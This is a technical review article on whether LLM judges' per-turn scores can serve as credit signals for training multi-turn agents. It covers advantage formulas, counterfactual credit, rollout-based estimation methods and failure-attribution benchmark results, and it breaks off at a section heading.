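# Can turn scores from LLM judges be trusted as credit signals for training agents?

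## What is a turn score, and how does it enter training?

Language models increasingly work as agents, which pursue a task over many actions, such as searching the web, running code or clicking through an online shop, and read the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In many tasks, success or failure is known only at the end, and the final result doesn't show which actions led to it. One remedy is to have a second language model, the judge, read the record of the attempt and rate every action. These ratings are called turn scores. When they are used in training, the agent learns to do whatever the judge rates highly, so it can pick up bad habits from errors in the ratings.

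A *turn* is one message or tool call from the agent, plus the environment's response. Many papers call this a "step", and *T2SPO* (2026), which presents a training method for agents, uses the two words interchangeably. A *trajectory* is the record of all the turns in one attempt.

### A failed search in five turns

Take an agent with a search engine and this question: in which year was the architect who designed the Sydney Opera House born? (The attempt below is invented, the facts about the building are not.)

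1. The agent searches for "Sydney Opera House architect". The results name Jørn Utzon, who won the design competition and left the project in 1966, and Peter Hall, who led the design work after him.
2. It opens a page about Hall.
3. It searches for Hall's date of birth and finds 1931.
4. It runs the same search in slightly different words and finds 1931 again.
5. It answers "1931".

Utzon was born in 1918, so the attempt fails. The *outcome reward* is the single score a trajectory receives at its end. In the setting *AdaStep* (2026) defines, the agent receives no reward before the last step, then 1 for success or 0 for failure.

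The 0 for this trajectory applies equally to a sensible opening search, a wrong click, a competent lookup of the wrong man, a wasted repetition and an answer that faithfully reports bad evidence. Longer tasks make this problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical agent trajectories at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a single wrong tool call at turn 3 makes a trajectory that long fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

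### One advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training algorithm that works from outcome rewards alone. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, give the central formula, which in plain notation is

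A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R over the group) / (standard deviation of R over the group)

R(i) is the outcome reward of attempt i, and A(i) is its *advantage*. Training raises the probability of the tokens the agent wrote if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the attempt.

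Suppose the agent tries the opera house question four times and succeeds twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Every token in a failed attempt gets −1, including the query in turn 1, even though the two successful attempts may well have opened with the same query. Such mistakes partly cancel across many groups, because a good opening search will appear in more successes than failures. GRPO can therefore learn from these rewards, but it needs many attempts.

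When all four attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This is common early in training. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the first iteration, all attempts failed in 9 of 16 task groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

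### From the judge's answer to a number

Fan and colleagues used JEV, a closed decision model, as their judge. A decision model answers a question with a typed output, here a probability, instead of generated text. Each request contains the task, the first observation and a log of the trajectory, with each action and the environment's response on one line. It ends with one yes/no question per step, about whether that step moved the agent closer to its goal, given the task and the earlier entries. The question text also lists what counts as progress, such as opening a place the agent has not yet searched, and what does not, such as repeating an action.

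How the log is shortened determines what information the judge has. On ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues cut each observation at 400 characters. On WebShop, the same cut would have left only one or two of the ten products on a results page, so they shortened each field separately. In the opera house task, a careless cut could remove Utzon's name from the results of turn 1, which would make the click on Hall look reasonable.

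The judge may receive the whole trajectory or only the *prefix*, the trajectory up to the turn in question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, compared the two with six models, withholding the outcome labels. In one trajectory, the agent must heat a mug and then put it in a cabinet. It puts the mug away cold, takes it back out, heats it and returns it. Given only the prefix, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and the later opening of the microwave at 0.20. Given the whole trajectory, it scored the placement at 0.60 and the opening of the microwave at 0.76. This ranks the two steps correctly, but 0.60 is still high for a step that the agent had to undo.

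A designer can also give the judge the outcome. Fan and colleagues put it in the last line of the log. Wei and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to judge the turns of a search agent and included the correct answer in the prompt. This helps a lot with the opera house attempt, because the correct answer, 1918, gives the judge a reason to trace where 1931 came from. But revealing a failure could lower every score, including that of the sound first search. Fan and colleagues found little sign of this on ALFWorld. Actions without effect scored the same in won and lost episodes, and the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did.

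The wording of the question put to the judge matters as much as the context. Liu and colleagues asked either whether the task would succeed after the action or whether the action helped achieve the goal. When the whole trajectory is visible, the first question has the same answer at every turn, and JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. With the second question, the gap was 0.36.

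Turn scores take different forms. JEV returns a probability between 0 and 1 for each step. The judge that Wei and colleagues used gives values from −1 to 1, and a comparison method in *PAIR* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini grade every step from 1 to 10. *StraTA* (2026) uses no separate judge. After the run, the agent itself lists the steps that neither contributed to success nor followed its strategy, and each listed step receives a fixed penalty.

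Cost depends on how many calls the judge needs. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a separate call for every turn means N × T calls for N attempts of T turns. Four five-turn attempts at the opera house question would take twenty calls. The paper's own method avoids this by taking turn rewards from a patient simulator instead of a judge. Fan and colleagues put up to 24 questions in one request and paid under 20 dollars for a whole ALFWorld training run.

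### Adding the scores to the advantage

Raw scores cannot go straight into the formula, because some judges are generous and others harsh. The usual step is to compare each score with the others in the group and add the result, with a weight, to the advantage from the outcome:

A(i,t) = A(i) + w · c(i,t)

Here t numbers the turns, w is the weight and c(i,t) is the normalised score of turn t in attempt i. To normalise the scores, Liu and colleagues only subtract the group's mean, and they set w = 0.5. Fan and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, and they set w = 1 on ALFWorld and w = 0.3 on WebShop. All tokens in a turn receive that turn's value.

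Suppose a judge scores the five turns of the failed search 0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the scores of all turns in the four attempts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The first turn's centred score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, its advantage becomes −1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.85. If the trainer also standardises the score, it becomes 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2, and with a weight of 1 the advantage is −1 + 1.2 = +0.2.

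| Turn | Judge's score | Advantage from outcome alone | With centred score, w = 0.5 | With standardised score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the architect | 0.8 | −1 | −0.85 | +0.2 |
| 2. Open the page on Hall | 0.1 | −1 | −1.20 | −2.6 |
| 3. Look up Hall's birth | 0.4 | −1 | −1.05 | −1.4 |
| 4. Repeat the lookup | 0.1 | −1 | −1.20 | −2.6 |
| 5. Answer "1931" | 0.2 | −1 | −1.15 | −2.2 |

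The same five scores lead to quite different training. With centring and a weight of 0.5, the judge shifts each advantage by at most a fifth, and training still discourages the opening search, only less. With standardised scores and a weight of 1, training encourages that search even though the attempt failed, which is the correction that turn scores are meant to supply. If the judge had instead swapped the first two scores, giving 0.1 to the search and 0.8 to the click on Hall, the group's mean and standard deviation would be unchanged, but the wrong click would receive the search's +0.2. Any recipe that lets turn scores override the outcome does so whether or not the scores are right.

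In a group where every attempt fails, A(i) is zero and only the judge's term remains. Fan and colleagues count this as a main advantage of their method, since useful steps in failed attempts finally earn something. It also means that early in training, when such groups are in the majority, nearly everything the agent learns about the task comes from the judge. (The trainer they used does also penalise invalid actions.)

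In the opposite case, a judge gives almost every turn the same score, so centring leaves values near zero and the outcome alone determines the credit. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for judges that score whole reasoning traces: a score that is constant within a group does not help rank the traces after GRPO's normalisation. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal scores, so Liu and colleagues do not divide at all, and Fan and colleagues never divide by less than 0.1.

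The choice of comparison group can mislead the agent even when the individual scores are fair. Untrained agents on WebShop mostly buy the wrong product, so in the first iteration Fan and colleagues measured a mean score of 0.08 for buying and 0.46 for searching. Purchases generally scored low against a single average for all actions, so the agent learned to browse and to buy less. To correct this, they compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. In the opera house task, the agent could similarly learn to answer less often if most early answers are wrong.

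In this additive scheme, each turn receives only its own score, so the click on Hall in turn 2 gets no extra penalty for the three poor turns that follow from it. Wei and colleagues instead trained their search agent with PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They attach the judge's score to the last token of the turn, and PPO passes part of it back to earlier tokens. Fan's team and Liu's team both report that agents trained with the added scores succeed more often than agents trained on outcomes alone.

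### Outcome, quality and contribution

"LLM as a judge" covers at least three jobs, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Judging the outcome means deciding whether the task succeeded. The prompt in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tells the judge to act as a sceptical auditor, disregard the agent's own claims of success and reply with one word, SUCCESS or FAIL. The reply for the opera house attempt should be FAIL, and a judge that has the correct answer is very unlikely to get this wrong. Judging outcomes is easy to confuse with scoring steps because the same model can do both. *PAIR* uses GPT-4o-mini to grade final answers and to score individual steps, but keeps the two uses separate, with different prompts and inputs.

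Judging a turn's quality means deciding whether it was well done given what the agent knew, while judging its contribution means deciding whether it changed the chance of success. In turn 3 of the search, the query is precise and finds exactly what the agent was looking for, so the turn's quality is high, but it contributes nothing because Hall's date of birth doesn't help the agent find Utzon's. A careless query can also contribute by happening to find the right page.

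Training needs a score for how much a turn contributed to the outcome, but judge prompts often mix contribution with the quality of the turn. Fan and colleagues' ALFWorld question is about progress, but under its criteria a visit to any unsearched place that could hold a needed object earns credit, even if the place is a cupboard that turns out to be empty. This is a defensible judgement of quality, because the agent has to search such places to find the object. Zhang warns against combining plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified "credit", and treats judges' scores as proxies until someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent acts differently.

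### Prompted judges and trained process reward models

A *process reward model* also scores intermediate steps, but its developers train it to do so on labelled examples. According to *TRCA* (2026), either people label the steps by hand, or a program derives the labels from the results of running the agent many times from a given point to the end of the task or searching a tree of continuations. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls human step labels for agents prohibitively expensive and adds that process reward models often fail to generalise to other tasks or environments.

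A prompted judge needs no step labels or training, and a team can move it to a new environment by rewriting the question, which explains much of its appeal. Prompted judges are sometimes called process reward models, as JEV is in the title of Fan and colleagues' paper. Developers who train a process reward model can hold back some of their labels and measure how often the model disagrees with those labels. A team that only writes a prompt has to collect labels before it can measure this.

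## What would a correct turn score be, and could a judge know it from the text?

A correct turn score would equal the turn's *credit*, which is the expected outcome after the turn the agent took minus the expected outcome after an alternative from the same state. The usual alternative is whatever the agent tends to do at that point. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, a method for training reasoning models, write this as the true advantage:

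A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. V(s) is the expected reward from s, averaged over the actions the agent might take.

In the failed search for the opera house architect, turn 2 opened a page about Peter Hall instead of Jørn Utzon. Suppose the agent opens each page half the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time from Utzon's page and 20% of the time from Hall's (these rates are invented). Then V(s) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55, and the credit for opening Hall's page is 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35.

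### Credit depends on the comparison

A turn's credit depends on what the agent would have done instead. Compared with opening Utzon's page, the click on Hall has a credit of 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Compared with guessing a year immediately, which might succeed 5% of the time, its credit is 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15. The same click can therefore be harmful or helpful, and the trajectory doesn't determine which comparison to use.

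The low scores for purchases on WebShop, which Fan and colleagues had to correct for, involve the same ambiguity. A wrong purchase is worse than searching again and then making a better purchase, but it is no worse than browsing endlessly, because an agent that never buys anything never succeeds.

Credit also depends on the agent that finishes the task. Suppose that later in training the agent has learned to check who designed a building before it answers, and now succeeds 85% of the time from Hall's page and 95% of the time from Utzon's. If it still picks each page half the time, V(s) is 0.90 and the click on Hall lowers the chance of success by only 0.05, a seventh of the earlier drop. The text through the click is the same in both cases. A score that was right early in training can therefore be wrong later, even if the judge and the prompt stay the same.

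A judge's preference can also be reasonable but wrong for the reward the agent is trained on. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which proposes training agents from comparisons alone, checked two language-model judges against the reward that each lander went on to collect. When one of two landers crashed, the judges ranked the pair correctly almost every time. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed with the reward in only 62–66% of pairs. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to the hand-written reward, which included details that were not part of the goal in the judges' instructions.

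Zhang combines these dependencies in one definition, here in simplified notation:

Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′)]

R(a) is the reward of a run with the turn the agent took, and R(a′) is the reward of a run from the same state with a reference turn a′. The difference between them, Δ, is a definite number only once the researcher has specified where a′ comes from, which agent continues after the turn, how long it may run, how the reward works, and how randomness is handled in the two runs. Asking a judge whether a step "helped" leaves almost all of these choices unspecified.

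### Correct turns that earn nothing and flawed turns that cost nothing

The opening search for "Sydney Opera House architect" is a correct turn. If the agent opens with that search in almost every attempt, Q(s, a) and V(s) are nearly equal, so the turn's credit is close to zero. The judge in the earlier example gave this turn 0.8, which is a fair score for its quality but not for its credit.

Such turns are common, at least in mathematics. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated a model's chance of success before and after each reasoning step on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In one of their examples, a single step supplies the key insight, and the model always completes the solution from there. The later steps are correct and necessary, but they have no credit because the model would have got them right anyway.

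Turn 4 of the failed search is flawed because it repeats a lookup that has already worked. But by then the agent has mistaken Hall for the architect and will almost certainly fail, so the repetition doesn't lower its expected reward. This again depends on how the reward is defined. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained some of their search agents on a reward that subtracts 0.05 for each search call, and the repeated lookup would lower that reward by 0.05.

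The wrong answer in turn 5 also has a credit near zero if this agent rarely reconsiders there, because its chance of success was already close to zero. The same answer loses a great deal compared with going back to check who designed the building. A label that names the turn that caused a failure, as in failure-attribution benchmarks, doesn't give the size of the loss or the value of the other turns.

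Scores for quality or progress can still help training, but they add an auxiliary objective. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's term in their method is one, and that it can change the behaviour that training converges to.

### What a restored state settles and text may not

Zhang's survey gives two formal results on when it is possible to know a turn's credit. Proposition 1 covers the case where researchers can restore the exact state before the turn. From that state, they run the agent onward once with the turn it took and once with a reference turn, then subtract the rewards. If both actions are possible in that state and the two branches follow the same declared rules, the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ. A single sample may be wrong, but the estimates are not systematically too high or too low.

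Showing the model the same text again doesn't fully restore the state. A web page may have changed since the first visit, a tool may have reached its rate limit, and a database holds more than the rows the agent saw. The model's internal state may also differ slightly. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much they vary.

Proposition 2 shows that the text history, the action and the outcome alone can leave even the sign of the credit undetermined. Zhang's proof uses an abstract hidden variable, but an invented example is easier to follow. A booking agent pays either by card or by voucher. Each customer account has a flag that is on or off with equal probability and never appears in the log. An unlogged setting makes the agent pay by card when the flag is on and by voucher when it is off. The text before the payment is always the same, and every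 booking succeeds.

Two sets of rules fit these logs. In one, cards work on every account and vouchers work only on accounts with the flag off. In the other, vouchers work on every account and cards work only on accounts with the flag on.

| Hidden flag | Logged payment and result | Card / voucher outcome if cards always work | Card / voucher outcome if vouchers always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Card, success | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
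| Off | Voucher, success | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Average credit of card over voucher | | +½ | −½ |

The logged payments succeed in both worlds, so the logs are identical, even though paying by card is better in one and worse in the other. More logs would not help, because comparing logged runs reveals credit only if the agent sometimes takes each action in the same state and nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. Here the flag breaks both conditions. A judge might favour cards because they are widely accepted, and it might be right, but it would be relying on general knowledge, and the logs could not confirm its answer.

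Proposition 2 proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In many trajectories the text contains everything relevant, and a judge with the correct answer can easily see that Hall's date of birth is useless. But even a complete log shows only one path, while Q and V are averages over possible paths, most of which did not happen. To arrive at −0.35 for the click on Hall, the judge would have to predict how often this particular agent notices its mistake. A judge that knows the subject well could still get this wrong, because it depends on the agent's habits.

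Restoring the state can still undervalue a reasonable turn when the agent lacks information. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, is looking for a mug and opens an empty cupboard. The cupboard is empty in every replay of that room, so the turn compares badly with opening the right one, even though the agent had no way of knowing where the mug was. Showing that searching cupboards is sensible would require averaging over many rooms with mugs in different places. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from missing information and from reasonable exploration, and observes that most current methods do not.

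### Where a judge's score stands as evidence

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four tiers of evidence. The strongest are *restored-state interventions*, in which researchers rerun the agent from the same state with a different action. *Observational comparisons* use logged runs and support a causal claim only under the two conditions that the booking example doesn't meet. In a *model-relative counterfactual*, a model predicts how the run would have continued. HCAPO, one of the methods in the survey, does this by having a language model read the finished trajectory and write alternative continuations for each turn. The weakest tier contains *predictions and proxies*, such as ratings of progress, which may correlate with credit but don't test another action.

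Judges' scores belong to the two weaker tiers unless someone has calibrated them against real continuations. JEV's probability that a step made progress is a proxy. A judge's estimate of what would have happened if the agent had opened Utzon's page is a model-relative counterfactual, because it depends on how the judge expects the agent and the search engine to behave. Giving the judge the outcome, as Fan's team did, does not raise the tier because, as Zhang points out, knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

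The tiers limit what we can conclude from a score, but the score can still be useful. Fan and colleagues' agents had higher success rates, which is good evidence that the scores helped on those tasks. It is not good evidence that the scores measured credit, because a rough rule that discourages pointless actions could also improve an agent.

### Measuring credit by running the agent again

The direct way to estimate credit is to let the agent finish the task many times from the same point and average the results. Each run is a *rollout*, and the average is a Monte Carlo estimate. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) runs K rollouts from the state before a reasoning step and K from the state after it. The step's estimated advantage is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it, and training applies this advantage to every token in the step. This is fairly easy in mathematics,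 because the model can restart from just the problem and the solution so far.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with rollouts. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. VinePPO took up to three times less wall-clock time to reach the best accuracy of the methods they compared it with. They tested it on mathematics problems, though, where continuing a solution requires no web pages or tools.

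Getting even the sign of one turn's credit right can take many rollouts. In an illustration by Surio and colleagues, an agent succeeds 55% of the time after a given turn and 45% of the time if it takes an alternative from the same state. The turn's credit is +0.10. If we run one rollout with the turn and one with the alternative, with independent randomness, the probability that only the first succeeds is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30, and the probability that only the second succeeds is 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20. Almost half of all pairs tie.

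The difference within a pair has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. Under the usual normal approximation, the average over J pairs has the right sign 95% of the time when

J = 1.645² × 0.495 / 0.10² ≈ 134

That is about 268 rollouts for one turn. A trajectory of 64 turns, the average in the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, would need 8,576 pairs if every turn had a credit of this size. Halving the credit roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Each rollout may also include searches, code execution or clicks in a simulated shop.

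Training does not need this precision at every turn. VinePPO's gradient estimate is unbiased even with one rollout per state, so random errors tend to cancel over many updates. A judge uses much less compute, but its errors may not cancel. If it consistently overrates repeated searches, every update pushes the agent towards repeating them, and more data makes that push more reliable.

### Giving both runs the same luck

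Much of the noise in these comparisons comes from what happens after the turn. The agent may happen to choose a good follow-up query in one run and a bad one in the other, even if the turn under test made no difference. TWICE, a method from Surio and colleagues, removes part of this noise by giving both runs the same random numbers.

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, which is equivalent to adding a random number to every possible token's score and taking the highest total. TWICE generates these numbers from a key made from the episode, the turn, the line and the position within the line, so that another run can reuse them. To test a turn, it samples an alternative with fresh random numbers and then continues with the original run's numbers. If the alternative is a slight rewording of a query that brings up the same pages, the later turns will usually be identical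 too. The two runs then tie, whereas independent runs could easily have ended differently by chance.

Sharing the random numbers leaves the average difference unchanged but multiplies its variance by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the two runs. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, which would reduce the 134 pairs in the example to about 58. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with very small effects and only 0.21 for those with the largest, so the method reduces the number of pairs most where credit is hardest to measure. Their theory also implies that halving a small effect only doubles the number of pairs needed, provided that few pairs show an effect in the wrong direction.

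To check the estimates, the team took 1,036 decisions from a search agent's attempts at 400 questions and estimated the true advantage of each from 128 rollouts. They then counted how often each method gave credit with the wrong sign on the 612 decisions with an estimated advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction. In the table, CRR compares the original run with one independently sampled alternative.

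| Source of credit | Wrong sign | Tokens per update, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one value for the whole attempt | 31.8% | 1.0 |
| Branches of a search tree | 24.9% | 1.0 |
| CRR, independent alternative | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO, two rollouts per state | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| TWICE, shared random numbers | 6.9% | 1.7 |

These results come from one preprint by the team that designed TWICE. Ties don't count as wrong signs in the 6.9% figure, and 71% of the pairs in training tied. Surio and colleagues also used a small artificial task where they could calculate the true credit. With ties broken at random, a single pair got the sign right 56% of the time with shared numbers and 57% with independent ones. Shared numbers did better only with more pairs, reaching 89% against 76% at sixteen pairs. Still, ties are much less harmful in training than reversals, because a tie adds nothing to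 the update while a reversal pushes the agent the wrong way.

The reference values are also noisy. The 128 rollouts are split into 64 before the decision and 64 after it, so the difference has a standard error of up to about 0.09. Some decisions with an estimated advantage just above 0.05 probably have a true advantage of the opposite sign.

TWICE also requires tools that researchers can replay. A fixed collection of documents qualifies, but live web search needs a cache so that the same query returns the same results in both runs. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation fell to 0.36. They tested agents with at most eight search calls, far fewer than a long research task may need.

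### Agent teams with a complete record

Some teams of language models are easy to replay. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that solve mathematics problems by passing messages, such as a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that writes the solution. Each agent reads only the task, fixed templates and earlier messages, all of which the system records, so researchers can replace any message and let the team continue from there.

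C3 samples several alternative messages at one point, continues each to the final reward, and compares each message's average reward with that of the others. Only the later agents have to run again, so a two-agent team that tries two plans with four solutions each writes 10 messages, instead of the 16 that eight separate runs would take.

Another test, which seems to need less compute, deletes a message and measures how the result changes. This estimates the effect of the agent writing something rather than nothing, not whether its message was better than another it might have written. Chen and colleagues show that more rollouts do not reduce the resulting bias.

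C3 depends on a complete record. If a tool's output is random, researchers can resample it from the same distribution, which keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier. If the result depends on an outside database or website that they can neither record nor resample, the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues assume a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise, and this assumption would apply to many agents that work on live websites.

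Even with a complete record, there may be little credit to measure. Chen and colleagues took four alternatives for each team's opening message, ran four continuations from each, split the continuations into two halves and compared the rankings of the alternatives from each half. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the true values of the alternatives hardly differed in the ten-agent team, though noise also roughly doubled between the shortest and the longest chain. The ten-agent team's first agent, a Reader, had little influence on the final answer. A judge asked to rank the Reader's messages could still score them confidently.

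In the two-agent team, running the alternatives ranked them more accurately than predicting their value from the text. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references agreed with each other at 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same rollouts to score each alternative from its text reached only 0.29, and training it on two or four times as many rollouts did not close the gap. Hidden state cannot explain the critic's poor result, because the recorded text was the team's complete state. A strong prompted judge might do better.

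## How often do judges find the turn that caused a failure?

On Who&When, the benchmark that introduced this task in May 2025, the best prompting method initially identified the right step in about one in seven failed trajectories. The best methods of 2026 identify it in about half. How far these results apply to credit assignment depends on what the benchmark's labels mean, and experts often disagree about which step to blame.

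In *failure attribution*, a judge reads the log of a failed attempt and names the step that caused the failure or, if a team of models made the attempt, the responsible agent. This task is narrower than scoring every turn, but the failures are labeled with the correct answer, so researchers can count how often a judge is right.

### Who&When and its labels

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of teams of language models failing to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic tasks for AI assistants. In 126 of the logs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand, and the longest of these has 130 steps.

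An error is *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

Z is 1 if the attempt τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. In the failed search for the architect of the Sydney Opera House, the label would go to turn 2, where the agent opened the page about Peter Hall. Correcting the answer in turn 5 would also make the attempt succeed, but the label goes to the earlier turn.

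Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

*Step accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the judge names exactly the labelled step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the right agent, which is easier because an agent usually acts several times. *Accuracy with tolerance* is the share in which it names a step within a given distance of the labelled one.

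### The first results

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge and showed it the logs in three ways. *All-at-once* puts the whole log into a single prompt. *Step-by-step* reveals one step at a time and stops at the first one the judge considers a mistake. In *binary search*, the judge chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. The table gives the results when the judge also had the correct answer to the question.

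| Method | Agent accuracy, generated teams | Agent accuracy, Magentic-One | Step accuracy, generated teams | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step-by-step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it got the whole log in one prompt, but this method was the worst at naming the step, and on the short logs it named the step less accurately than a random guess. On the Magentic-One logs, 7% is about four trajectories, so the ranking of the methods there depends on very few cases.

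On the generated teams, step accuracy with the step-by-step method fell from 25.5% to 15.3%, again below chance, when the judge wasn't given the correct answer. The method's average over both sets of logs, with and without the answer, was 14.2%, which is the "one in seven" above.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also missed most of the labelled steps. When judging the Magentic-One logs step by step, OpenAI's o1 found 13.8% of them and DeepSeek R1 found 6.9%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods. They first gave the judge the whole log and asked which agent caused the failure, then had it check only that agent's steps one by one. This raised GPT-4o's step accuracy to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as a single prompt.

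### One prompt or many calls

When judges read the whole log in a single prompt, their results vary widely by model. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from earlier work for eight models used this way. Claude Sonnet 4 found 38.8% of the labelled steps in the generated teams' logs and 18.9% in Magentic-One's. GPT-4.1 found 21.9% and 3.4%, and Qwen3-32B found 8.7% and 1.7%.

FALAT, the method Rafi's team proposes, calls a model many times. Before it looks at individual steps, it writes down what a proper solution would require, because a log can be consistent and still follow from an early mistake. It then summarises the log at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps. For each pair of these, it classifies the later step as building on an earlier error, introducing a new one or correcting the old one. For each of the top three candidates, it judges whether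 fixing the step would have produced the right answer. Finally, it compares the winner with the steps up to two places away.

With MiniMax 2.5 as the judge, FALAT scored 46.0% on the generated teams and 25.9% on Magentic-One. With DeepSeek V3.2 it scored 38.0% and 29.1%, so its best results on the two sets, 46.0% and 29.1%, came from different judges. Weighted by the number of trajectories, its score on the whole benchmark was about 40% with MiniMax 2.5 and 35% with DeepSeek V3.2.

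Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, report the highest overall figure, 52.7% with the model GLM-5.2. Their method, DeFA, first builds a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what happened to it afterwards, and uses a final call to choose the decisive error from this smaller set.

One example shows why the links matter. A team of agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the benchmark's label does, rather than to step 12 or step 19.

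Deng's team ran every method with the same judge models. The table gives the results with GLM-5.2. The last column covers 300 text trajectories from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant an error at a known step.

| Method | Who&When, exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
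| Step-by-step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Best of four other published methods | 43.5% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

The single prompt was off by exactly one step in 28.8% of the Who&When trajectories, more often than it was right. When any answer within three steps counted as correct, it did almost as well as DeFA, and with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge it did better, at 72.8% against 69.0%. The extra calls therefore mainly help to pick the exact step, since a single prompt often gets close too. However, more than two thirds of these logs have ten steps or fewer, so a window of three steps on either side covers much of a typical log. A miss by one step still matters for credit, because it penalizes the wrong action and often the wrong agent.

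The newest models may need less help from methods like these. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five closed models from 2026 on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the labelled steps in the generated teams' logs and 35.7% in Magentic-One's. Claude Opus 5 found 50.8% and 35.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 46.0% and 39.3%. All three match or beat the best figures that FALAT achieved with older models.

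This comparison is rough for two reasons. The paper labels its results as direct prompting, but its numbers for the small open models are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the step-by-step method, so the closed models may not have worked from a single prompt. The percentages are also consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 trajectories. If the second set has 28, 35.7% is 10 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 54%.

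### Missing inputs and unused information

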